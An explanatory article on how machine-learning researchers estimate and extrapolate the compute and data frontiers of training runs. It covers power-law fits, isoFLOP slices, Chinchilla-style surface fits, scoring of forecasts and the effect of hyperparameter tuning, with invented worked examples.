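# Extrapolating the Compute and Data Frontiers of Training Runs: Methods and Measured Accuracy

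## What is the efficient frontier of a set of training runs, and why extend it?

The efficient frontier of a set of training runs, which many papers call the Pareto frontier, is the curve of the best results the runs reached at each level of resources. Developers draw it from many small runs and then extend it to larger budgets to predict the result of an expensive run before they pay for it.

A training run is one complete training of one model with fixed settings. It uses compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and data, which for a language model is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Compute depends on the amount of data because every token passes forward through the whole model to produce a prediction and backward to correct it. For the usual kind of language model, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates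 about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, compute is then $C \approx 6ND$. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

A training run produces a model and a measure of how good it is. For language models, the usual measure is loss, the model's prediction error on text, where lower is better. At a loss of 3.6, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 2.7% (as a geometric average), and at 3.0, about 5%. Other fields use a task score, such as accuracy on a set of test questions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the score is the reward the agent collects.

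A developer can usually do only one training run at the largest scale. As Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the developer tends to know the compute budget beforehand, from the number of chips and the weeks available, and has to fix the model's size and the amount of data before starting. A poor choice wastes compute. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. From more than 400 smaller runs, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on about four times the data, would do better with the same compute. They trained one, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

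Small runs also help developers choose between methods. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final run. Comparing two designs in small runs therefore saves money if the same design is also better at full size, even when nobody needs to know the exact final loss.

### Six invented runs

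Suppose a team trains six small language models. The numbers below are made up, but the compute column follows the $6ND$ rule and is in units of $10^{18}$ FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (units) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 million | 1 billion | 1 | 3.600 |
| 2 | 333 million | 2 billion | 4 | 3.280 |
| 3 | 167 million | 4 billion | 4 | 3.400 |
| 4 | 1,333 million | 1 billion | 8 | 3.350 |
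| 5 | 167 million | 8 billion | 8 | 3.330 |
| 6 | 667 million | 4 billion | 16 | 3.024 |

One run dominates another if it equals or beats it on every resource and on performance, and beats it on at least one of them. Run 2 dominates run 3 because it used the same compute and half the tokens and reached a lower loss. It also dominates run 5, which used twice the compute and four times the tokens and got a worse result. Runs 3 and 5 are therefore not on the frontier.

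Run 2 reached a lower loss than run 4 with half the compute, but run 4 used half as many tokens. If tokens are plentiful, run 2 dominates run 4 and the frontier consists of runs 1, 2 and 6. If tokens are scarce, run 4 stays on the frontier. So the team has to decide which resources count before it can say which runs are efficient.

With compute alone on the horizontal axis, the frontier is a staircase. The best loss is 3.600 for any budget from 1 unit up to 4, then 3.280 up to 16, then 3.024. A seventh run with a better learning rate could lower any of these steps. A smooth curve through the corners is a guess about models that the team did not train, but a reasonable one, since a sweep (a planned set of runs that vary size, data or settings) can only cover so many combinations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the frontier from a limited sweep as noisy and jagged, and replaces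 it with the lower convex hull, the tightest curve that bends only one way and has no points below it.

Real sweeps are much bigger. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) did over 6,000 training runs for *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, a paper on models that fill in missing entries in tables. They saved copies of each model partway through training, counted every copy as a candidate, and removed the dominated ones.

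### Three curves that share the name

Researchers use "frontier" for at least three curves. All of them come from the same function, which relates performance to compute and data, but they differ in what the planner holds fixed.

The compute frontier gives the best performance at each compute budget when the planner can choose any model size and amount of data within that budget. In the example, runs 1, 2 and 6 lie on it. A developer with plenty of text and a fixed number of chips can use it to estimate how good a model those chips can produce and how large the model should be. Hoffmann and colleagues drew the frontier on a chart of model size against training tokens. Contour lines on the chart join combinations with equal loss, and the frontier crosses each contour at the point that takes the fewest FLOP.

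The data-compute frontier fixes the performance instead. If the team needs a loss of 3.36 or better, runs 2, 4, 5 and 6 all qualify, but only run 2 (4 units of compute and 2 billion tokens) and run 4 (8 units and 1 billion tokens) are efficient. A planner can use this curve to see how much data extra compute would save, or how much compute extra data would save. The question arises naturally in reinforcement learning, where the agent has to collect its data by acting and can train on the same data many times. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve by changing the updates-to-data ratio, which is the number of training steps per new piece of experience. A higher ratio reduces the experience needed and, over most of the range, increases the compute. Each level of performance has its own curve, and a higher target moves the whole curve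 outward.

A third kind of frontier gives the best performance for a combined budget, $F = C + \delta D$, where $\delta$ is the price of data in units of compute. It suits a team that pays for both compute and data from one budget. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin et al., 2025) notes that the price can also be in hours, so the budget can be a deadline. Suppose the invented team has a budget of 14 units. If a billion tokens costs 1 unit, run 2 costs 6 and is the best run the team can afford. If a billion tokens costs 6 units, run 2 costs 16, which is over budget, and run 4 becomes the best choice at 14. The two runs cost the same when a billion tokens costs 4 units.

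When data is free, the combined-budget frontier is the same as the compute frontier, so work on web text, which is cheap, can often ignore the difference. The difference is large when data is expensive. In an illustrative calculation, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) raises the price of data relative to compute a thousandfold, from roughly that of web text to that of expert-written labels. The best plan then spends 86% of the budget on data instead of 12%, and the model trains on each example about 1,250 times instead of about three.

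### Power laws, and leaving the tested range

To extend any of these curves, a planner needs a formula. The usual one is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Loss itself rarely follows one forever, because some of it never goes away: nobody can predict every next word of a text, however large the model. The loss that the fitted curve approaches as model and data grow without limit is the irreducible loss, $L_0$, and whatever lies above it is the excess loss. The compute frontier then has the form

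$$L(C) = L_0 + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $A$ sets the height of the curve and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast excess loss falls.

The three runs on the invented compute frontier fit this form with an irreducible loss of 2.000. Their excess losses are 1.600, 1.280 and 1.024, so each fourfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by a fifth, and $\alpha$ is about 0.16. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that halving the excess loss requires $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much of the resource, which is about 74 times the compute here.

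The approach goes back to 2017, when Hestness, Narang and colleagues found power laws between error and the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues extended the idea to language model size and compute, with trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the Kaplan team's advice on how to split compute between model size and data.

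Hestness and colleagues also described the range over which the power law holds. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing, and the error curve is flat. As data grows, error falls as a power law, then flattens again at the irreducible level. Their measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, while most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, so a planner has to measure the exponent for each kind of model.

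Predicting the loss of an 8-unit run on the invented frontier is interpolation. The formula gives about 3.14, and the measured runs at 4 and 16 units would limit the error if the formula were slightly wrong. Predicting a 64-unit run is extrapolation. The formula gives 2.82, but no larger run constrains the curve, so the forecast depends on the power law continuing with the same exponent and irreducible loss. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, here 64/16, or 4. Small runs constrain the irreducible loss only weakly. If run 6 had ended at 3.044, less than 1% higher, the same fit would give an irreducible loss of 2.38 instead of 2.00.

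### Scoring a prediction

The most common score is relative error in loss, the gap between predicted and measured loss divided by the measured loss. If the 64-unit run had a loss of 2.88 against a forecast of 2.82, the error would be about 2%. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found no widely adopted model change that rested on a difference of less than 4%. Repeated runs of one design can also differ by up to 3.5%, so they took about 4% as the best accuracy worth expecting. That looks too lenient for planning a budget, because going from 16 to 64 units lowers the loss by only about 7%, and a 4% error is more than half of that. Relative error also looks smaller because the denominator includes the irreducible loss, which scaling can't change. Measured against excess loss, the same 2% error is 7%.

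An average error over many runs can also mislead. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to cheaper runs and tested them on 112 expensive ones. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had the largest error of any formula near the best split between the two, at 3.47%. Planners would choose runs in that region, but the formula's average error over all the runs looked better.

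Accuracy points are the natural unit for forecast errors on benchmark tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a curve to the smallest models in a family, predicts the scores of the larger ones, and reports the absolute difference between predicted and actual scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast of 0.70 for a model that scores 0.75 is off by 0.05, or five points.

A planner also wants a prescription for model size and amount of data, which is scored by how far its values lie from the best ones. A good loss forecast does not guarantee a good prescription. Hog and colleagues could extrapolate loss on synthetic tables and scores on real ones about equally well, yet the best split between model size and data differed between the two measures. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting methods put the best model for Gopher's compute at 40 billion parameters, but they trained Chinchilla at 70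 billion. A moderate error in size raises the loss only slightly, because the loss curve is shallow around its lowest point.

An accuracy score is stronger evidence if the forecaster chose the method before seeing the results it predicts. Refitting known runs is the weakest evidence. The formula above has three adjustable numbers and the invented frontier has three runs, so the fit is perfect whether or not the power law is true. A held-out test is better evidence because the forecaster leaves some runs out of the fit, ideally the largest, and then predicts them. But researchers can still try formulas until one predicts the held-out runs well. Lourie and colleagues guard against this by fitting on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, comparing methods on models with 67 to 134 million, and keeping models with 268 million for the final test.

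A forecast registered before a run cannot be adjusted to fit the result. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the release page for one model in an open suite called Delphi, reports such a forecast. The team predicted the loss of its largest run, a 25-billion-parameter model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, based on 300 times less compute. The prediction was within 0.2% of the final loss. This was one run with one fixed set of training rules, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

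## How is the frontier estimated from a sweep?

Most runs in a sweep fall short of the frontier, so a forecaster has to estimate the frontier before extrapolating it. Hoffmann and colleagues described three ways to do this in 2022, and most later studies use one of them. The first keeps only the best runs, the second compares runs that used equal compute, and the third fits a single formula to every run.

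### Keeping only the best runs

The most direct method is to drop every dominated run and fit a curve to the rest. Hog and colleagues did this for their models of tables, fitting $L_0 + AC^{-\alpha}$ to the checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominated. Their 6,075 runs covered four budgets from $10^{13}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP, with 4,050 runs at the smallest budget and only 86 at the largest. For scores capped at 1, such as accuracy, they fitted the formula to one minus the score so that no forecast could exceed 1.

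The fitted curve forecasts performance but not which settings to train with. To predict those, the team used the surviving copies to fit a power law between compute and each setting, such as the number of parameters or the largest table used in training.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the procedure only to find the best model size and number of training tokens for a given amount of compute. They trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to estimate its loss at every amount of compute up to its total. At each of 1,500 compute values, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. Power laws fitted to these points showed that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as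 $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is compute. Both therefore double when compute quadruples.

The procedure needs no theory of how size and data combine, but it does need a dense sweep, which few people can run at large compute budgets. The fit also leaves out most of the runs in the sweep. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of models for setting insurance prices, estimates the irreducible loss once from the frontier runs. It then holds that value fixed while fitting a curve of loss against data for each family of models, so each fit has one fewer free parameter.

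### Slices of equal compute

In an isoFLOP slice, every run uses the same compute, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The smallest models in the slice lack capacity and the largest see too little text. The lowest loss lies somewhere between. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes $N$ on $D = C/(6N)$ tokens.
2. At each budget, fit a parabola to loss against $\log N$ and take its lowest point as the best model size, $N^*$.
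3. Fit a straight line to $\log N^*$ against $\log C$. Its slope is the power at which the best model size grows with compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets $C$ from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and models of up to 16 billion parameters. The best model size grew as $C^{0.49}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.51}$, almost the same exponents as before.

A parabola approximates any smooth curve well near its minimum, but a loss slice is usually lopsided further out. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can bias the estimated optimal model size. The procedure also needs model sizes on both sides of the minimum at every budget, including the largest. Each parabola has three fitted numbers and the final line has two, so a study with nine budgets estimates 29. Each fit is simple, though, and has a single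 solution that standard software finds immediately. That probably explains the method's wide use. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users.

Some slices locate their minimum much more precisely than others, so *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) estimates the uncertainty of each minimum and gives the uncertain ones less weight when fitting the final line.

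The fit gives a recommended model size and amount of training data for a given compute budget. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the method at nine budgets to diffusion models, which produce text by refining many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. For the compute used by an existing diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, the fitted optimum was 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. The slices do not directly forecast loss, but a planner can do so by fitting a second power law through the lowest loss in each slice, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling.

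### Fitting one surface to every run

The remaining procedure treats loss as a surface over model size and data:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, written $L_0$ in the compute formula. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues took this form from statistical theory, which splits a model's error into the part that no model can avoid, the part due to a limited model and the part due to limited training. Theory for simpler cases suggests that $a$ and $b$ should be about 0.5, but the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28.

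This fit uses every run, including those far from the best split, provided that the sweep varies model size and data separately. It forecasts the loss for any combination of size and data, and it also estimates the irreducible loss, the best split at each budget and the penalty for departing from that split. But its five parameters have to be found together by numerical search, which can go wrong.

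The surface fit did go wrong in the original paper. For a model of 67 billion parameters, it implied 4.1 trillion training tokens, while the best runs implied 1.5 trillion and the slices 1.7 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to a slight bend in the frontier that affected the surface fit most. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a simpler cause. They recovered 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, left out five outliers and refitted the formula, which gave $a = 0.348$, $b = 0.366$, $A \approx 482$, $B \approx 2{,}085$ and an irreducible loss of about 1.82.

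At Chinchilla's compute, this surface recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two procedures do. The original surface implied about 70. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed that the team's software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the result so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit.

The 2022 paper also introduced error by printing the data exponent as 0.28, rounded from the 0.2849 in its source files. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who reuses a published surface needs its exponents to three or four digits.

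### From the surface to the compute frontier

The compute frontier follows from the surface by algebra. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule $C = 6ND$ against a full count of operations and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10 for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, so it is accurate enough here. Putting $D = C/(6N)$ into the surface leaves a formula with only the model size to choose:

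$$L - E = A N^{-a} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{b}.$$

A larger model shrinks the first term and, because it leaves compute for fewer tokens, raises the second. At the minimum the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$a\,A N^{-a} = b\,B D^{-b}.$$

Solving this together with $C = 6ND$ gives the best size and the best amount of data:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a/(a+b)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{1/(a+b)}.$$

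At the best split, the data term is $a/b$ times the size term. The excess loss is therefore $(1 + a/b)$ times the size term, and substituting $N^*$ gives the frontier:

$$L(C) = E + \left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right) A\, G^{-a} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-ab/(a+b)}.$$

This has the same form as the compute formula $L_0 + AC^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = ab/(a+b)$ and a different constant in front. The exponent is smaller than both $a$ and $b$ because added compute is split between parameters and tokens. To halve the excess loss, the planner has to halve both terms, which takes $2^{1/a}$ times the parameters and $2^{1/b}$ times the tokens. Compute grows by the product of these two factors.

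Small differences in $a$ and $b$ therefore have a large effect on the predicted compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents give $\alpha \approx 0.178$, so halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. The unrounded original exponents give $\alpha \approx 0.155$, which raises this to about 88 times.

### A toy law

A made-up surface with $a = b = 0.5$ and $E = 1.8$ keeps the arithmetic easy:

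$$L(N, D) = 1.8 + \frac{5{,}051}{N^{0.5}} + \frac{20{,}205}{D^{0.5}}.$$

The frontier exponent is $0.25/1 = 0.25$, so sixteen times the compute halves the excess loss. With these constants, the excess loss is 1.0 at $10^{18}$ FLOP and the best split is 16 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Best data (tokens) | Size term | Data term | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
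| $10^{18}$ | 102 million | 1.6 billion | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 408 million | 6.5 billion | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| $2.56 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,633 million | 26.1 billion | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.05 |

A team that keeps only its best runs has just the first and last columns. The loss falls by 0.50 over the first sixteenfold step and by 0.25 over the second. If each further step lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, all the remaining steps together lower it by another 0.25, to an irreducible loss of 1.80. The forecast for one more step, to $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, is 1.925. The estimate of the irreducible loss comes entirely from how quickly the improvements shrink.

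A team working with slices might take the middle budget and train models of 102, 204, 408, 816 and 1,633 million parameters. The losses would be 2.425, 2.330, 2.300, 2.330 and 2.425, and the parabola would have its lowest point at 408 million. Doubling the model size from that point raises the loss by only 0.03, so a little noise can move the estimated minimum far from the true one.

A surface fit would recover all five constants from these runs and others at different budgets, even if the sweep missed the best split at every budget. With real, noisy runs, the estimate also depends on several of the forecaster's decisions.

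### Choices inside the fit

Fitting the formula requires a measure of how far it misses each run. The simplest is the squared difference between predicted and measured loss, which is the natural choice if random variation between runs is equally large at every scale. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence against that assumption in six real sweeps. Comparing the logarithms of the two losses instead penalises relative misses. On the toy law, a miss of 0.02 then counts almost twice as much at a loss of 2.05 as at 2.80, so the curve follows the larger runs more closely, which is usually what a forecaster wants.

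Hoffmann and colleagues fit the logarithm of the loss using the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers by penalizing small errors quadratically and large ones linearly. They set the threshold between the two at 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. With higher thresholds, the fit favored small runs and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. Li and colleagues tried four error measures on three datasets and found that this choice mattered somewhat less than others, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

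The search for the best constants also needs care. Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 points and kept the best result. Czech and colleagues use the fact that once $a$ and $b$ are fixed, the formula is linear in $E$, $A$ and $B$, so least squares can find those three, with none allowed to be negative. That leaves only $a$ and $b$ to search, and every point on a fine grid of their values can be checked.

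Even if the search finds the best fit, quite different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published sweeps with the standard procedure and looked for other surfaces that matched the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated these surfaces to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed between surfaces by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread came from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on a synthetic sweep, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75.

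They recommend reporting the whole range of near-best forecasts instead of a single curve. A wide range means that the fit alone gives little reason to expect the chosen curve to be accurate, though it still can be. Marin's Delphi forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss at the same extrapolation factor.

Next, the forecaster has to decide whether to use copies of the model saved partway through training. They require little extra compute, since one run can supply dozens of points. But developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A copy saved halfway through therefore has a higher loss than a run planned to end there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this is one reason why Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into model size instead of data. Every point on Hoffmann and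 colleagues' own envelope came from the last 15% of a run.

Finished runs avoid the problem but require one full run per point. Other teams keep the learning rate constant, so that a model's loss at any step fairly measures a run of that length. Hog and colleagues did this, as did *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). But the resulting frontier describes training at a constant rate, so a final run that lowers its rate will not follow it exactly. Li and colleagues found that including mid-training checkpoints only sometimes made the fit more stable.

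Most careful studies measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new set of runs at random from the sweep, allowing repeats, and refit the formula each time. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which runs were in the sweep. Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times with their 240 runs. Their 80% interval for the exponent relating the best model size to compute was about 0.05 wide, while the 2022 paper reported one 0.001 wide. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The same software error made their interval too narrow, because the search barely moved from its starting point in each refit.

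If the sweep includes several copies from each run, the bootstrap should resample whole runs, because copies from the same run share its settings and random variation. Bootstrapping cannot show that the formula is wrong, because every refit uses the same formula.

Held-out runs test extrapolation better when they are larger than the fitted runs, because a random selection mostly tests interpolation. From a sweep of 404 runs, *Skaling* held out the three largest model sizes (36 runs), then the three largest amounts of data for each remaining size (66 runs). That left 302 runs for the fit, and seven much larger runs served as a final test. Hog and colleagues trained 45 more models at ten times their largest fitted budget, with settings close to those their fit recommended. Such tests should be more common. Most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed reported no meaningful validation.

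*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises checking whether a fitted formula's errors look random, because systematic errors suggest that the formula is missing something. The additive surface fails this check in *Skaling*. It is accurate in the middle of the sweep, but its errors grow to several percent in the corners, where a small model trains on a lot of text or a large model on little, and the sign of the error changes from corner to corner.

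### Other formulas

Several alternatives to the additive surface are meant to fix this or other weaknesses. In the table, every letter except $N$, $D$, $x$ and $n$ is a fitted number or, in the last row, a fitted curve.

| Form | Formula for loss | Fitted numbers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive surface | $E + A/N^{a} + B/D^{b}$ | 5 | (the baseline) |
| Tied coupling | $\left[(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + D_c/D\right]^{\alpha_D}$ | 4 | Size and data interact; no irreducible loss |
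| Free coupling | $E + \left(A/N^{a} + B/D^{b}\right)^{k}$ | 6 | Interaction of adjustable strength |
| Broken power law | $L_0 + A x^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}$ | $3 + 3n$ | $n$ bends, in one resource $x$ |
| Farseer | $u(N) + v(N)\,D^{-w(N)}$ | 9 | The data exponent changes with model size |

The tied coupling is the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues. With unlimited data it reduces to a power law in model size with exponent 0.076, and with an unlimited model to a power law in data with exponent 0.095. Between these extremes, the benefit of more data depends on model size. The formula has no irreducible loss, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that performance must level off before the loss reaches zero. Li and colleagues tried to refit it but repeatedly got the absurd result that the best amount of data was one token. They suspect that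 the 2020 paper left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

In the additive surface, doubling the data reduces loss by the same amount at every model size. *Skaling* tests this on the 404 runs by estimating how the gain from extra data changes as the model grows. The estimated change differs from zero across the whole sweep, and most of the estimates show larger models gaining more.

The free coupling allows for this by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power $k$, where $k = 1$ gives the additive surface. For example, suppose $k = 0.5$ and extra data halves the data penalty from 0.50 to 0.25. The loss falls by 0.13 if the size penalty is 0.50, and by 0.18 if a larger model has reduced the size penalty to 0.10.

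The best split has the same algebraic form as before, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises the sum raised to a power. The frontier exponent becomes $k \cdot ab/(a+b)$. The coupled formula also works with a sweep that uses much less compute, varying data only for the smallest models and model size only on the shortest runs. For the larger of the two sweeps in *Skaling*, this design used about a tenth of the full grid's compute.

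The broken power law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), can fit curves that bend. It smoothly joins $n + 1$ power laws. For each bend, $d_i$ sets where it occurs, $f_i$ how gradual it is, and $c_i$ how much the exponent changes. With no bends, it is the ordinary compute formula. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that a simple power law cannot follow the flat start of many real curves. Some curves also get worse for a while before improving again.

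With enough bends, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that its forecast is accurate. It also describes one resource at a time and doesn't cover the split between model size and data.

When Hog and colleagues restricted their sweep to large training tables, one of their accuracy measures stayed flat, then rose sharply, then improved slowly. They compared several formulas for fitting this curve, including broken power laws. The formula with the smallest error on held-out points predicted better results for the restricted sweep than for the full sweep, which is impossible because the full sweep contains the restricted one. They chose a formula that avoided this problem but had a somewhat larger held-out error.

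Farseer, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, gives each model size its own data curve. The authors trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million GPU-hours, and fitted the formula in stages:

1. For each model size, they subtracted the loss at $\sqrt{2}$ times the data from the loss at the original amount. Everything that depends only on model size cancels out, and the differences followed a power law in data.
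2. They fitted smooth curves, $v(N)$ and $w(N)$, to show how the height and exponent of that power law change with model size.
3. They subtracted the data term from the measured losses and fitted a third curve, $u(N)$, to the remainder, which combines the irreducible loss and the penalty for limited size.

Each of the three curves has the form $e^{pN^{q} + r}$, which makes nine fitted numbers. Because the data exponent now varies with size, a planner has to find the best split numerically. Li and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, whereas it would stay constant in the additive surface with $a = b$.

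Further variants add terms for text that a model sees more than once. Each added term requires runs to estimate, and most of the surveyed papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50. Fitting a nine-parameter formula to a sweep of that size leaves few runs for testing.

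## What makes an estimated frontier wrong before it is extended?

A fitted frontier can be wrong even within the range of compute the sweep covered. The best run at each budget may fall well short of what that budget allows, the team may have counted model sizes in a misleading way, or the fitted curve may not match the runs. Any forecast from that frontier will include these errors.

### Too little tuning

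A run reaches the true frontier only with good hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training. These include the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments). Lourie and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to find good ones. They trained language models at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, and drew seven settings at random for each run. The ranges were wide, with the highest learning rate 10,000 times the lowest. At each of the four smallest sizes they tried more than 800 combinations, so they could work out what a team that tried fewer would have found.

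With 4 combinations per size, the best runs followed no scaling law. With 16, they were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it accurately predicted the larger models held back for testing only with 256. Other refinements, such as tuning separately for each amount of data, improved a law that was already recognisable.

Small models need a longer search because fewer of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such combination for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model needs about 16 tries to reach 73%. Coming within 0.1 bits per character is still not enough to place a point on the frontier.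 At roughly four characters per token, that margin is nearly 0.3 nats of loss per token, about what the invented frontier gains between 4 and 16 units of compute.

Near the best combination of hyperparameters, loss rises like the sides of a bowl, steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lourie and colleagues call the number of directions that matter the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, and estimate that it falls to about one as models grow. By their analysis, the expected shortfall after $M$ random tries shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$, so halving it takes four times as many tries when $\gamma = 4$ but only 1.4 times as many when $\gamma = 1$.

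Poor tuning hurts small models most, so it changes the frontier's shape as well as raising it. Fitting the invented frontier's losses of 3.600, 3.280 and 3.024 gives a forecast of 2.82 at 64 units. If the team had tuned its two smaller models badly and measured 3.700 and 3.320, the same fit would give 2.79, which is too optimistic because part of the apparent gain from compute comes from better tuning. If only the smallest model had been badly tuned, the losses would be 3.700, 3.280 and 3.024 and the forecast would be 2.87. This is too pessimistic because the gains seem to shrink faster than they do, which makes the fitted irreducible loss too high. A planner who only suspects poor tuning can't tell which way to correct the forecast.

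Thorough tuning at small sizes takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes uses about a third as much compute as the billion-parameter run.

The figure of 256 tries applies to a blind search over very wide ranges, for one family of models and one dataset. A team that starts from settings known to work should need fewer. Lourie and colleagues also note that the effect of model size on sensitivity might differ under schemes that automatically rescale the settings as a model grows.

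A close fit is weak evidence that the models were well tuned. Li and colleagues trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters at several learning rates and fitted the additive surface to different selections of the runs. The resulting laws varied widely. In the selection with the smallest fitting error, every model used the learning rate that suited the largest one, so the smaller models were trained at the wrong rate.

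### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Tuning was also part of the best-known dispute about frontiers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is training compute, while in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found about $C^{0.50}$. Given 100 times the compute, a planner following the older rule would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times the text. Under the newer rule, model size and text would each grow tenfold.

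Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning-rate decay, which Kaplan's team had timed for much longer training than most of its compute budgets allowed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others with more than 900 training runs. They started from a setup close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent at each stage and the optimal model size each fit predicts for the compute used to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

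| Setup | Exponent for best model size | Recommended size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Constant rate instead of decay, other settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 77 billion |

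The last column extrapolates the fits by a factor of about 23,000, so modest changes in the exponent produce a fortyfold difference in size.

Kaplan's team counted compute without the output layer, which turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This omission understates the compute of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%, so the recorded compute starts too low and rises too steeply with model size.

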